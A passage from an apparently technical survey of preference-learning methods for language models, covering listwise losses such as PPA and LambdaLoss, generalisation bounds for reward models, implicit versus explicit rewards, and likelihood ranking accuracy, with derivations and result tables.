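$$\max \mathrm{DCG} - \mathrm{DCG} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

The weights of the misordered pairs always add up to at least the lost DCG, and each of those pairs has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2$. When the policy ranked the three answers about the sky C, A, B, the lost DCG was 0.20 and the weights of the two misordered pairs added up to 0.30. The LambdaLoss framework is based on bounds of this kind.

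A bound on the loss of DCG does not make the lambda loss consistent. The weights change whenever two responses swap ranks, so the lambda loss jumps at those points and is not convex. With two responses, minimising the lambda loss still gives the best order for DCG, even if users disagree. In the original laptop example, B's advantage of 0.7 for 40 per cent of users outweighs A's advantage of 0.3 for 60 per cent.

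With three responses, training with the lambda loss can fail to rank them by average gain. Suppose response P has a gain of 0.6 for every user, Q has a gain of 0.3 for every user, and R has a gain of 1 for a fifth of users and 0 for the rest. The average gains are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, but training converges to scores of about 2.3 for P, −0.3 for Q and 0 for R, which put R above Q. Every user gains more from P than from Q, so every comparison between them lowers Q's score, while R beats P for a fifth of users. Ranking R above Q lowers the expected DCG by only 0.013, but more data would not correct it. Yue and Burges (2007) examined the optimality of LambdaRank, the method behind these weights, by experiment.

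Such failures occur only when labels disagree, and alignment datasets often contain no disagreement. A reward model typically gives each response one fixed label, so sorting by label is best for DCG, NDCG and the ranking error. If scores are unrestricted, all the losses in this section then lead to that order. One loss can outperform another only because of the limits of the model, the amount of data or errors in the labels.

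### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) trains the policy to maximise a smoothed version of NDCG. Whereas sorting puts each response in exactly one position, the paper's method, PPA, uses the implicit rewards to compute what fraction of each response belongs in each position, then sums the gains weighted by those fractions. A temperature parameter controls how closely the fractions approximate sorting.

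They offer two theoretical arguments for PPA over DPO. The first is that NDCG reaches 1 only when the list matches the labels, whereas DPO's average loss over all pairs can fall below $\ln 2$ while a pair is still in the wrong order. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, listed from the best response to the worst, have a loss of 0.662. But this compares a perfect NDCG with an imperfect DPO loss. An average DPO loss below $\ln 2 / 3$, or about 0.23, guarantees that three responses are in the right order. An NDCG slightly below 1 does not, since the answers about the sky have an NDCG of 0.967 in the order A, C, B.

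The other argument concerns pairs in which the reference model gives the worse response the higher probability. Zhao and colleagues state that PPA reverses more of these pairs than DPO does. They model training as a random shift in the log-probability gap, and assume that PPA's shifts are smaller and less variable than DPO's but more often positive. These assumptions already give PPA much of the advantage, but the conclusion still doesn't follow from them. Suppose the reference gaps have a standard deviation of 1, PPA's shifts average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and DPO's average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. All the assumptions hold, but PPA reverses only about 8 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs and DPO about 62 per cent, because PPA's shifts are usually too small to overcome the initial gap.

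PPA has a theoretical advantage over both of these because it is consistent with NDCG if the scores are unrestricted. The fractions depend only on the scores, so when labels vary between users, averaging the objective replaces each normalised gain with its average. The objective approaches its highest value only as the scores spread out in the order of those averages, which is the best order for NDCG. However, the objective isn't convex, and training may not reach the maximum.

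Zhao and colleagues tested PPA on lists of eight responses that a reward model had labelled. The table gives win percentages against each model's starting version, as judged by a second reward model and by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

| Loss | Qwen 0.5B, reward model | Qwen 0.5B, AlpacaEval | Llama 8B, reward model | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 73.0 | 59.6 |
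| SLiC on all pairs | 63.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| ListMLE | 63.0 | 57.1 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| Lambda loss | 62.3 | 58.7 | 71.8 | 60.4 |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 74.3 | 61.3 |

PPA leads in every column, but its lead over DPO is between 0.4 and 4.4 points, and the best pairwise loss is never more than 1.4 points behind. Each AlpacaEval figure has a margin of error of more than three points. Human raters preferred PPA's responses to DPO's in 55 per cent of roughly 100 comparisons, a result that could easily be due to chance.

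The results also give little support to NDCG as a target. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature to approximate NDCG more closely, the model tended to get worse. They suggest that forcing an order on several good responses with similar labels reduces the probability of some of them. Very accurate approximations also bring back the plateaus that make ranking measures hard to optimise.

The shape of PPA's loss may explain some of its advantage. For a list of two, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of $\sigma(-u/T)$, where $u$ is the winner's score minus the loser's and $T$ is the temperature. This sigmoid loss is bounded, which limits the influence of wrong labels. A fair test of the list objective would compare it with the same sigmoid loss on pairs.

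### Learning from the top choices

A full ranking of eight responses includes many comparisons between poor ones, where labels are least reliable. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, therefore use only the order of the top $K$ items. With $M$ items in order of preference, the Plackett-Luce probability of the top $K$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{M} e^{s_j}}.$$

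The order of the remaining items is ignored. Cai and colleagues argue that this teaches the model finer distinctions than picking a single winner does, and that it suits users who look only at the first few results. They also vary $K$ between queries and start training with small values. They apply the method to recommendation and product search, where the language model ranks items for a user who does see a list.

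If a Plackett-Luce model fits the preferences, every $K$ leads to the same scores. Otherwise $K$ can change the result. In the example with X, Y and Z, the model fitted with $K = 1$ reproduces the shares of first choices, which are 40 per cent for X, 35 for Y and 25 for Z. It therefore puts X first, although 60 per cent of people rank X last. Fitting the same people's full rankings puts X last. Asking annotators only for their favourite response can also put first a response that most people rank last.

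Another approach keeps the full ranking and allows for errors in it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a correction to ListMLE based on the worst ranking that could have been the true one. Under the Plackett-Luce model, that ranking is the reverse of the policy's current order, so there is no need to search through the permutations.

Tang and Feng apply a wider range of choice models to alignment. They assume that the probability of a choice depends only on the scores of the available responses, and that maximum likelihood can estimate those scores. Their four theorems derive the loss for each choice model and type of feedback. None of the theorems proves that minimising the loss ranks responses correctly when the choice model is wrong.

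Tang and Feng's best results come from a Mallows model, in which the probability of choosing a response depends on its rank, not its score. With two responses, the better one is chosen equally often whether it is slightly better or much better. The exact loss for a pair is the ranking error multiplied by a weight for the prompt. To make this loss trainable, Tang and Feng replace the step in the ranking error with a sigmoid, which gives the same bounded shape as PPA. The table shows win percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The top-two feedback comes from lists of five responses.

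| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair per prompt | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs from the top-two ranking | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce on the top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows on one pair per prompt | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows on the top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The Mallows model trained on the top two scores 12.8 points higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. It already scores 8.5 points higher when trained on pairs, so most of the gain comes from the loss rather than the richer feedback. Adjusting for length shrinks the lead over DPO to 0.7 points, so longer answers account for much of it.

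The comparison between the second and third rows is the better evidence for lists. Both methods used the top-two rankings, but the one that kept them whole did better by 9.2 points, or 7.1 after the length adjustment. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, however, DPO on all pairs did about as well as ListMLE. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more sample-efficient under the Plackett-Luce model, but found that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in practice.

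Deeper rankings did not help much either. With five responses, the Mallows model won 51.2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons when it learned from the best response alone, 53.0 with the top two, 52.6 with the top three and 51.1 with the full order. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Training took 3.5 hours on lists of five, compared with 2.3 hours on pairs.

Haldar and colleagues prove that if an unrestricted policy reaches the exact optimum, it never gives a worse response a strictly higher implicit reward than a better one. The theorem assumes that each response has a fixed true utility, that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, and that the loss gives higher-ranked responses relatively more weight as winners than as losers.

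However, the theorem allows ties, which matter for one of the two versions that performed best. That version, based on total variation, raises the implicit rewards of some responses and lowers those of the others, both without limit. At its optimum, it separates roughly the better half of the candidates from the worse half but does not order the responses within either half. The other version, based on reverse KL, can order all of them. Yet the total-variation version produced better writing on three of four models, so a finer ranking was evidently not what improved the writing. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the total-variation version won 81.2 per cent of comparisons with the untuned model, against 70.1 for reverse KL and 56.5 for the list version of DPO.

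### Position discounts when a model writes one response

In search, the weight of a position can represent the probability that a user looks at it or clicks on it, as Cossock and Zhang note. A chatbot's user normally sees one response rather than a list. The equivalent weight for each response would be the probability that the model writes it, and the quality measure would then be the expected gain $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,G(y)$.

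The logarithmic discount has no fixed relation to those probabilities. It always gives the second response 63 per cent of the first one's weight and the eighth 32 per cent. But if people prefer one response by 70 to 30 and both are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy writes the preferred one 2.3 times as often when $\beta = 1$ and thousands of times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. PPA's lists also mix the outputs of several models, so the policy may hardly ever write the response in first place. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), an earlier version of the PPA paper, justifies the discount on the grounds that many generation tasks focus on the top-ranked items, especially the first. That would support counting only the first place, as when a reward model picks the best of several drafts, but not this particular curve.

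The discount doesn't affect the best order for DCG, because sorting by average gain is best for any decreasing weights. It can change the best order for NDCG, because it is also part of the normaliser. For example, when 64 per cent of users have the laptop fault, raising the second position's weight from 0.63 to 0.9 moves A ahead of B in the best order. With fixed labels, the discount and the normaliser don't affect the best order and only change how much each mistake counts during training.

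That weighting can still matter in practice. In LiPO, replacing the discount with a constant made the results worse. But PPA did not benefit from more emphasis on the top positions. Discounting by the inverse square of the position lowered the small Qwen model's win rate from 64.3 to 62.5 per cent under the second reward model, and counting only the top four positions lowered it to 61.9. Changing the gains from $2^{\psi}-1$ to $\psi$ lowered it less, to 63.5.

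Mohri and Zhong leave the ranking of whole lists to future work. The consistency results for list losses assume the scores can take any value, so they cannot show whether emphasising the top of the list is a good use of a model's limited capacity.

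## Whether a learned ranking holds for new comparisons

The consistency results so far assume unlimited comparisons. For a finite training set, statisticians use generalisation bounds, which limit how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. Most of these bounds assume independent examples, but preference pairs are often not independent.

### Twenty-eight pairs from eight responses

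The LiPO experiments used eight responses to each prompt, which make 28 pairs. If an annotator ranks the eight from best to worst, the seven comparisons between neighbours determine the other 21. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so a ranking carries at most 15.3 bits of information, while 28 independent binary labels could carry 28 bits. A model's mistakes are also correlated, because badly overrating one response can put as many as seven pairs in the wrong order.

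Part of this dependence is easy to handle. The 28 pairs can be split into seven groups of four, with every response appearing once in each group. If the eight responses are drawn independently, the four pairs in a group are independent too, and a 1963 result by Wassily Hoeffding gives a guarantee for the average over all 28 pairs that is at least as strong as the one for a single group. But all 28 pairs share a prompt, and a model that misinterprets the prompt may misrank most of them.

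The safe thing to count is therefore prompts. Suppose we test a finished model on $n$ independent prompts, and $\hat R$ is the average share of pairs it misranks per prompt. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 per cent confidence,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 prompts, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points. Treating the 28,000 pairs as independent would wrongly shrink it to 0.7 points. The correct allowance is usually between the two. If the results on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 28,000 pairs give about as much information as 4,400 independent ones. Because pairs from the same prompt are correlated, a test is also too easy if its prompts appear in the training file with other pairs of responses.

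### A bound for a model chosen by training

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training picks whichever function in the class fits the data best, and a large class is more likely to contain one that fits by luck. A classical bound adds a term for this. Pukdee and colleagues use it for $n$ independent preference pairs: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

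$$R_\Phi(h) \;\le\; \hat R_\Phi(h) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal H) + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_\Phi(h)$ is the average logistic loss on the training pairs, and $M$ is the highest loss that any function in the class can have on one pair. The middle term contains the Rademacher complexity,

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\Delta h_i\Big],$$

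where each $s_i$ is a fair coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$. It measures how well the class can fit random labels. Dividing the whole right side by $\ln 2$ gives a limit on the ranking error.

If the scores are weighted sums of fixed features and no gap can exceed 10, the complexity is at most $10/\sqrt n$ and $M$ is about 10. With 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the two added terms total 0.78, more than the loss of a model that gives both responses in every pair the same score. With a million pairs they total 0.08, and the bound starts to be useful.

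If a large network with the same limit on its gaps can memorise random labels, giving every pair a gap of 10 in the direction of its label, then its complexity is 10 and the bound allows an excess loss of 20 however many pairs there are. The network may still generalise well, but the bound can't show this because it has to cover the worst function in the class as well as the one that training finds.

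### Responses that the data barely cover

For weighted sums of features, statisticians can say more. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of the response, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They show that the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the logistic loss converge in a semi-norm. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

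$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big((\hat w - w^*)\cdot\big(\phi_i - \phi_i'\big)\Big)^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{c^2\, n}.$$

The left side is the average squared error in the predicted gaps, over the pairs that people compared. The constant $c$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ among the gaps $u$ that the class allows. The bound depends on $c$ because the logistic loss is nearly straight at wide gaps, where a large error in the gap barely changes the loss. If the class allows gaps up to 3, the factor $1/c^2$ is about 490.

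The semi-norm of an error can be zero even when the error is not. If the two responses in every training pair are equally polite, the pairs contain no information about the weight on politeness, and that weight can be very wrong without affecting the left side of the bound. The bound therefore covers new pairs that resemble the training pairs, but a policy trained to maximize the reward may produce responses that differ in ways the training pairs did not.

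Suppose people have compared responses A and B 9,800 times, and A usually wins. Fifty other responses have each been compared with A only four times, and each would beat A 30 per cent of the time in the long run. If every response has its own score, any that wins three or four of its four comparisons is ranked above A. Each of the fifty has an 8 per cent chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent. A policy that maximises the learned reward without any other constraint then writes a response that most people like less than A. The average error over the 10,000 comparisons can still be tiny, since 98 per cent of them are between A and B.

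Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail, and that a pessimistic version does well under an assumption about coverage. Pessimism means judging each response by the lowest reward that the data make plausible. In the example, three wins out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 25 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and four out of four with 47 per cent. Neither rate beats A, so the policy stays with A. It would also stay with A if one of the fifty were much better, so the guarantee needs data that cover the responses a good policy would write. The KL penalty is no substitute for pessimism, because it penalises a move towards a well-tested response as much as a move towards an untested one.

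Ranking longer lists does not change these results much. For Plackett-Luce preferences, Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate converges whether one fits whole rankings or splits them into pairs. But according to *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, guarantees of this kind do not improve as the lists get longer, and can even get worse, despite the extra information.

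### How well the comparisons connect the responses

Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which applies to any hypothesis class:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal H} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\,[f-g]}.$$

The value of $\lambda$ depends on how much score functions that disagree about the test responses also disagree on the pairs that people compared. If two functions disagree widely on the test responses but hardly at all on the compared pairs, $\lambda$ is close to zero, and we can't tell from the training data which of them is right.

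When there is a single prompt, each of the $m$ responses has its own unconstrained score, and the test treats all responses equally, the connectivity $\lambda$ is exactly $m$ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of a graph Laplacian. The graph has a point for each response and a line between each pair, weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. Its Laplacian is the matrix with the total weight of each point's lines on the diagonal and minus the weight of each pair's line in the off-diagonal entries.

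Suppose there are four responses, A to D, and we can collect 1,200 comparisons. The true gap between A and D is 0.5, so A beats D 62 per cent of the time. The table shows four ways to allocate the comparisons. The last two columns use the usual large-sample approximation for nearly even preferences.

| Comparisons | Connectivity | Standard error of the gap between A and D | Chance of ranking D above A |
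|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, 200 each | 2.67 | 0.10 | below 0.01% |
| B with each of the others, 400 each | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, 400 each | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| A–B and C–D 594 each, B–C 12 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 20% |

In the last row, every chain of comparisons linking A to D includes at least one of the same 12 comparisons. The gaps between A and B and between C and D are estimated more precisely than in the first row, because each pair has nearly three times as many comparisons. A test set collected in the same proportions would consist almost entirely of those two pairs, so it would make the worst design look like the best.

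Whether an error in a gap matters depends on how wide the true gap is. The order stays right as long as the error is smaller than the gap itself. If the average squared error is $e$, at most a share $e/k^2$ of pairs can have an error of more than $k$, and so

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{e}{k^2}$$

for any $k$, where $r^*$ is the true score. If 90 per cent of pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5 and $e = 0.01$, the accuracy is at least 86 per cent. Pukdee and colleagues call these true gaps margins, though they belong to the preferences and have nothing to do with a margin added to the loss. Their full theorem replaces $e$ with a bound that contains the Rademacher complexity and is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

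That theorem is useful as a guide to what matters, but its constants are too large to predict accuracy. For scores between −5 and 5, one factor in the proof is about 22,000. The bound on squared error also shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, compared with $1/n$ for linear rewards. The main version assumes that the class contains the true score.

The experiments on 16 artificial items fit the theory reasonably well. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widens the narrowest gaps without changing the order, gave clearly higher accuracy when data were scarce. Pukdee and colleagues also varied the quality of the losing responses. Using only very bad or only very good losing responses led to low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing losing responses to raise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were already wide.

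They then used real data. They kept an 8-billion-parameter Llama fixed and trained four linear rewards on its embeddings, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs that a strong reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
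| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity may explain why results are better on SHP than on the two safety datasets, even though SHP has narrower gaps. However, HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly wider gaps, yet its results are slightly worse. Four datasets are also too few to establish much, and they differ in topic and in how many of their labels are wrong.

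### Wrong labels and short training

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. Its theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC when training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Developers usually do stop early to avoid overfitting.

In this setting, every prompt has the same two possible responses, each one token long, say "yes" and "no". The right answer is "yes" for half the prompts and "no" for the other half. The network turns each prompt into an embedding of length one, and training changes only the output layer. The embeddings of the "yes" prompts cluster around one direction and those of the "no" prompts around another, following the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. A parameter $\gamma$ measures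 how tightly they cluster. Noise then flips each label independently with probability $\epsilon$.

At the start of training, each label pushes the output layer along the embedding of its prompt, towards "yes" or towards "no". Flipped labels push the opposite way. On average they shorten the total push by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$ but leave its direction alone, so a brief run still ends up with nearly the right boundary between the two groups. The danger is that the push becomes so short that random variation swamps it. With $N$ training prompts of dimension $d$ and sufficiently separated groups, Im and Li prove that the ranking error is at most

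$$C\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \epsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big),$$

for some constant $C$. With enough data, then, the error stays near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. The number of prompts required grows roughly as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, which means 25 times as many at 40 per cent noise as with clean labels. At exactly 50 per cent the expected error is one half. Flipping every label would produce a model with exactly opposite predictions, so the curve of expected error is symmetric about that point, and it runs nearly straight there.

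The guarantee depends mostly on the assumptions about the embeddings, which are stronger than they look. One condition in the full theorem requires the two clusters to point in nearly opposite directions, at least 157 degrees apart. Another limits the angle according to the size of the dataset. Both conditions can hold only if $N$ exceeds about 26 billion, although the theorem's stated minimum is 25.

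Im and Li checked the distribution on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The embeddings had an almost constant length of about 139.6 and an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with their own group's mean, which supports tight clustering. But the two groups' means were only 5.1 apart for one set of prompts and 18.3 apart for another. If both measurements use the same scale, the means were about 2 and 8 degrees apart, so both groups clustered around almost the same direction.

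The tests on Llama therefore support the trend but not the theorem. The prompts came from Anthropic's collection of statements that a model with a given trait would or would not endorse. Im and Li tuned the whole network for two passes, flipped between none and half of the labels, and averaged ten runs. For "willingness to make acausal trades", where the groups lay 18.3 apart, accuracy stayed high up to a higher level of noise than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they lay 5.1 apart and accuracy soon began to fall in an almost straight line. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets more widely and was the most robust to noise, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama separated them least and was the least robust. All three losses gave similar results.

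Assuming that labels flip independently is also optimistic. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers to better ones, their errors all favor the longer answer and don't average out. Because the two responses never change, the theorem applies only to new prompts.

### New wording

DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model behave differently on newly written responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both from the same networks, on the same pairs and with the same logistic loss, varying only how the score was computed. They compared reward accuracy, the share of pairs that each kind of score ordered correctly.

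A reward model multiplies the network's final internal representation of the response, $h$, by a list of weights. If only those weights change, one training step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ changes the score of any other response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

$$h_{\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\big).$$

A new response's score rises if the model represents it more like the winner than like the loser. Networks tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so what the model learns about one phrasing carries over to others.

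The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose the training pairs all prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the output layer. Each step raises the output for "Yes", lowers the output for "No", and leaves the outputs for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, so the difference between the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, when responses are one token long and only the output layer is trained, the implicit reward's accuracy is 50 per cent on tokens that never appeared in training, while a reward model can rank those tokens correctly if its representations are good enough. They contrast this with Im and Li's earlier result that implicit rewards can generalise to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

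With longer responses, the effect can reverse. Tokens that could fill the same position compete for probability, so making one wording more likely can lower the implicit reward of another with the same meaning. In a small experiment, models learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. The reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models' rankings were still 100 per cent accurate, but those from the implicit rewards were about 2 per cent accurate.

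Realistic data gave less extreme results. The table shows averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times with no parameters frozen.

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Chat, from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
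| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics, from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics, from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues explain the result in the first row by noting that new chat responses mostly express familiar kinds of content in different words. The third row shows a ten-point difference in the opposite direction, which they leave unexplained. So implicit rewards generalise worse to new wording, but not to every new domain. Implicit rewards' dependence on tokens can also help, for example in detecting a single wrong digit in a long calculation.

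They also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward does worse because its network must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Their theorem shows that a network can recognise good answers without learning to produce them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can separate right from wrong answers by a reward gap of 1 without making right answers more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. Right answers that started with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would still be too rare to see in practice. In an experiment on recognising closed tours that visit every point of a graph once, implicit rewards were 99.3 per cent accurate, against 98.0 for reward models, even though the networks used as implicit rewards generated no correct tours.

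### Preferences stated in the prompt

Most tests of reward models assume one standard of quality for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can change their ranking when the user asks for something different. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that this response suits better than the other three do. In an item about armed robbery, for instance, a terse, very formal response is paired with a request for a legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for a talk to teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

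Because the prompt states the preference, a single score function could rank every response correctly, unlike in the vaccine example, where the model had no information about how readers differed. Yet the best of 24 reward models put the right response first only 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. That model was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, which Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four responses at once. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, came within 0.11 percentage points of it. Skywork gave the same full ranking for all three versions of a prompt 58 per cent of the time, and Qwen did so only 16 per cent of the time.

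Skywork ordered 70 per cent of pairs correctly. The right response comes first only if it wins three comparisons, which would happen 34 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. It actually came first 49 per cent of the time, because all three comparisons involve the same response and so tend to succeed or fail together.

On the same benchmark, the Tülu 3 project's reward model put the right response first 39 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the implicit reward of the project's DPO model, which shares the same base network. This agrees with the findings of Razin and colleagues, although the two Tülu models did not come from a controlled experiment like theirs.

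Language models wrote the prompts and the responses. Each prompt was written for one response, which counts as the right answer. Other models filtered the items, and people checked a fifth of them. Some of the shortfall may come from items on which human readers would also disagree, so a model probably shouldn't be expected to score 100 per cent. Still, a model that gets half of these four-way choices wrong would often pick the wrong draft for a user with clear instructions.

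### What a bound for full-size networks would need

None of these theorems covers a full-size network that scores newly generated responses to new prompts. The bound for linear rewards requires fixed features, and Im and Li fix both the features and the responses. The general bound of Pukdee and colleagues allows any function class, but it guarantees nothing for a network complex enough to memorise its training data. A useful bound would have to measure sample size in prompts instead of pairs. It would also have to depend on the functions that a short training run can reach from a pretrained model, which are far fewer than those the network can represent.

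The new responses are the harder part, because tuning changes where they come from. Suppose both responses in each training pair are independent draws from the reference model, and tuning makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as before. A pair of new responses is then at most $C^2$ times as likely as it was in training, so

$$\text{ranking error on the policy's responses} \;\le\; C^2 \times \text{ranking error on the reference model's responses}.$$

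With $C = 10$, a reward model that misranks 1 per cent of the old pairs could misrank all of the new ones. Tuning can go much further than $C = 10$, since it changed the odds for the sky pair by a factor of 4,800.

A fresh test avoids this problem. If people compare pairs of the tuned model's responses to 1,000 new prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the reward model's error rate on such responses is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate, for a network of any size. The test can be run only after training, and its guarantee covers only the policy that wrote the responses. Another round of tuning against the same reward model changes the responses, so the test must be repeated.

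## Whether the tuned model ranks responses as people do

A model tuned with DPO ranks any two responses in two ways. The ranking by implicit reward, which reward accuracy measures, puts first the response whose probability has grown more, or shrunk less, since training began. The model's probabilities also rank the responses by how likely it is to write each one, and likelihood ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is the more likely. DPO's loss trains the ranking by implicit reward, but users read text sampled from the model's probabilities. The two rankings can disagree, as in the earlier example where the implicit rewards put A first on the sky pair but the model was still more likely to write B.

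When the score is an implicit reward, the consistency theorems and error bounds apply only to the ranking by that reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the accuracy of this ranking "contextual preference accuracy" and apply the square-root bound on excess loss to it. They point out that this accuracy does not determine which response is more probable, and that both responses may become less probable even as the ratio of their probabilities moves in the right direction.

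### Measurements of the likelihood order

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood ranking accuracy of a range of open models on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. They compared responses by total probability and also by average log-probability per token, because a long response has a low total probability whatever its quality. The table gives some of their results as percentages, where guessing would score 50.

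| Model | HH-RLHF, whole | HH-RLHF, per token | SHP, whole | SHP, per token | AlpacaFarm, whole | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 23.9 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.2 | 52.0 | 23.1 | 43.9 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7 | 51.8 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 53.2 |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1 | 51.4 | 23.4 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2 | 49.5 | 23.5 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
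| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5 | 50.9 | 23.4 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 54.3 |

The tuned models all score below 60 per cent here. DPO changes no score for Tülu or Zephyr by more than 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference tuning, scores nearly as high as Llama 2 Chat on HH-RLHF.

On one synthetic dataset, most models had a per-token ranking accuracy above 90 per cent, but preference tuning contributed little. Mistral 7B scored 93.5 per cent without it, and Zephyr scored 95.1 per cent after DPO. Scores were only 1 to 4 per cent on UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order and random guessing would score 4.2 per cent.

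### What perfect training would achieve

Some of these errors would remain even if training were perfect. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e$ raised to the reward gap over $\beta$. If a share $\eta$ of raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ and a Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap is $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, so

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

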